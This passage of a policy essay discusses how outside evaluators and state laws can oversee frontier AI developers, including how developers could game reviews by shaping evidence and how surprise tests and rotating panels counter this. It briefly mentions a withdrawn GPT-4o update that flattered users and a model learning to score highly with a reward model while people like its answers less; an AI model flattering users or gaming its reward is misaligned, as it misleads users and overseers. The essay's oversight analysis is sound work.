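Finally, developers should tell people about a limit when they encounter it. The uproar over Fable 5's hidden limit showed that a disclosure deep in a long system card isn't enough. A parent who links an account to a teen's should see a notice that alerts are not active yet, and another when they are. If OpenAI's explanation is right, these notices would have prevented both the Institute's mistake and the same mistake by parents, who have more to lose from it.

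### Objections from expertise and popularity

One objection to relying on outsiders is that they lack information that insiders have. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that ability had jumped once, with no lasting acceleration. Data on unreleased models made that reading much less plausible. A panel of ordinary readers could not have discovered this from the public report.

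But being an insider doesn't guarantee good judgment. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that its most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. The two figures measure different things, and a reader who knew only the first could badly overestimate the second. Oversight needs both expert evaluators with good access, who can check whether a developer's claims are true, and unbriefed readers, who can show whether the public will understand those claims correctly.

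Another objection is that public approval is a poor measure of safety. The withdrawn GPT-4o update did well with users because it flattered them, and a panel of users might have approved it for the same reason. Unbriefed readers should therefore answer questions with right answers, such as whether a parent will receive an alert on the first day. Asking them whether they trust the company would mostly reward reassuring language.

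### When developers predict evaluators too well

A developer that can predict how its evaluators will respond can use this knowledge to make its system safer, or to choose evidence that will satisfy them. Suppose evaluators review 80 safe systems and 20 unsafe ones, and approve 90% of the safe systems and 20% of the unsafe ones. The table shows what would happen, on average, if developers learned what the evaluators look for.

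| What developers do with the knowledge | Systems approved | Share of approved systems that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76 | 5% |
| Make 15 of the 20 unsafe systems safe | 86.5 | 1% |
| Shape the evidence so that evaluators approve 70% of unsafe systems | 86 | 16% |

The evaluators approve almost the same number of systems in the last two rows, and the developers' forecasts could be equally accurate in both. But an approved system is about 14 times as likely to be unsafe when developers shape the evidence. The public could not tell from a high approval rate or a good forecasting record whether developers were doing this. The same problem affects chatbot training, where a model can learn to get high scores from a reward model while people like its answers less.

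A developer could shape evidence without lying, by running several tests and submitting those with the best results, or by revising an argument until reviewers stop objecting. Revision is often an honest response to criticism, and reviewers can keep it visible by publishing a review of each version, as METR (2026) did when Anthropic changed its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Readers can then judge whether the company found better evidence or only improved the wording.

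None of the cases here shows a developer deliberately gaming a review, but evaluators might not notice if one did. After METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR acknowledged that its practices at the time wouldn't withstand a developer that tried to game them. Gaming is harder for outsiders to detect when the developer controls what evaluators can publish. Under its agreement with OpenAI, METR had to remove a passage about differences between a draft and the published paper on gpt-oss, because OpenAI considered drafts confidential. METR's conclusions stayed the same, but readers had less evidence of how OpenAI had responded to the criticism.

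Unannounced tests are one remedy. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous answers to 10% of the questions in a large collection. If the evaluator draws 20 questions at random after the developer has submitted the chatbot, the chance that it passes all of them is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the developer knows the 20 questions beforehand, it can correct the chatbot's answers to them so that the chatbot passes every time, even though it still fails almost 10% of the rest.

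Evaluators can test released products without permission, but they may then misunderstand how a feature works, as OpenAI says the Institute did. They could avoid some of these errors by sending the developer their findings shortly before publication and printing its reply, without letting it change the text. A surprise test of an unreleased model requires an agreement made in advance that guarantees access, because the developer could otherwise refuse.

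Changing the members of a review panel also makes it harder for a developer to learn what will satisfy them. But new members have to learn the subject, and they may reach a different verdict even if the system hasn't changed. The Institute could compare ChatGPT before and after the launch only because it kept its prompts the same. A review could use both fixed and fresh questions. If a developer's scores rise on the fixed questions but not on the fresh ones, it has probably prepared for the test without making its system safer.

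### What the law requires

Three US states have passed safety laws for the most advanced AI models, but only Illinois requires regular outside audits. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) sets out the duties, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes the audits.

| State | In force from | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
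| New York (RAISE Act) | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois (SB 315) | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

California's law requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require outside evaluation. Developers may redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. METR similarly listed the evidence missing from its own assessment of Anthropic.

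These laws do little to make safety reports understandable to outsiders. California's law requires a developer to publish its framework "clearly and conspicuously", which helps people find the document but not necessarily understand it. Developers must also write a "short and plain statement" of each critical safety incident, but they send it to a state office rather than to the public. The New York duties that The Paypers lists cover what developers publish and how quickly they report, not whether readers understand it.

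Audits won't necessarily fill this gap, because an auditor can confirm that every sentence in a report is accurate even if most readers draw the wrong conclusion from it. A state that wanted understandable reports could require developers to ask a sample of outside readers a few questions about a report's main conclusions and to publish the answers with the report.
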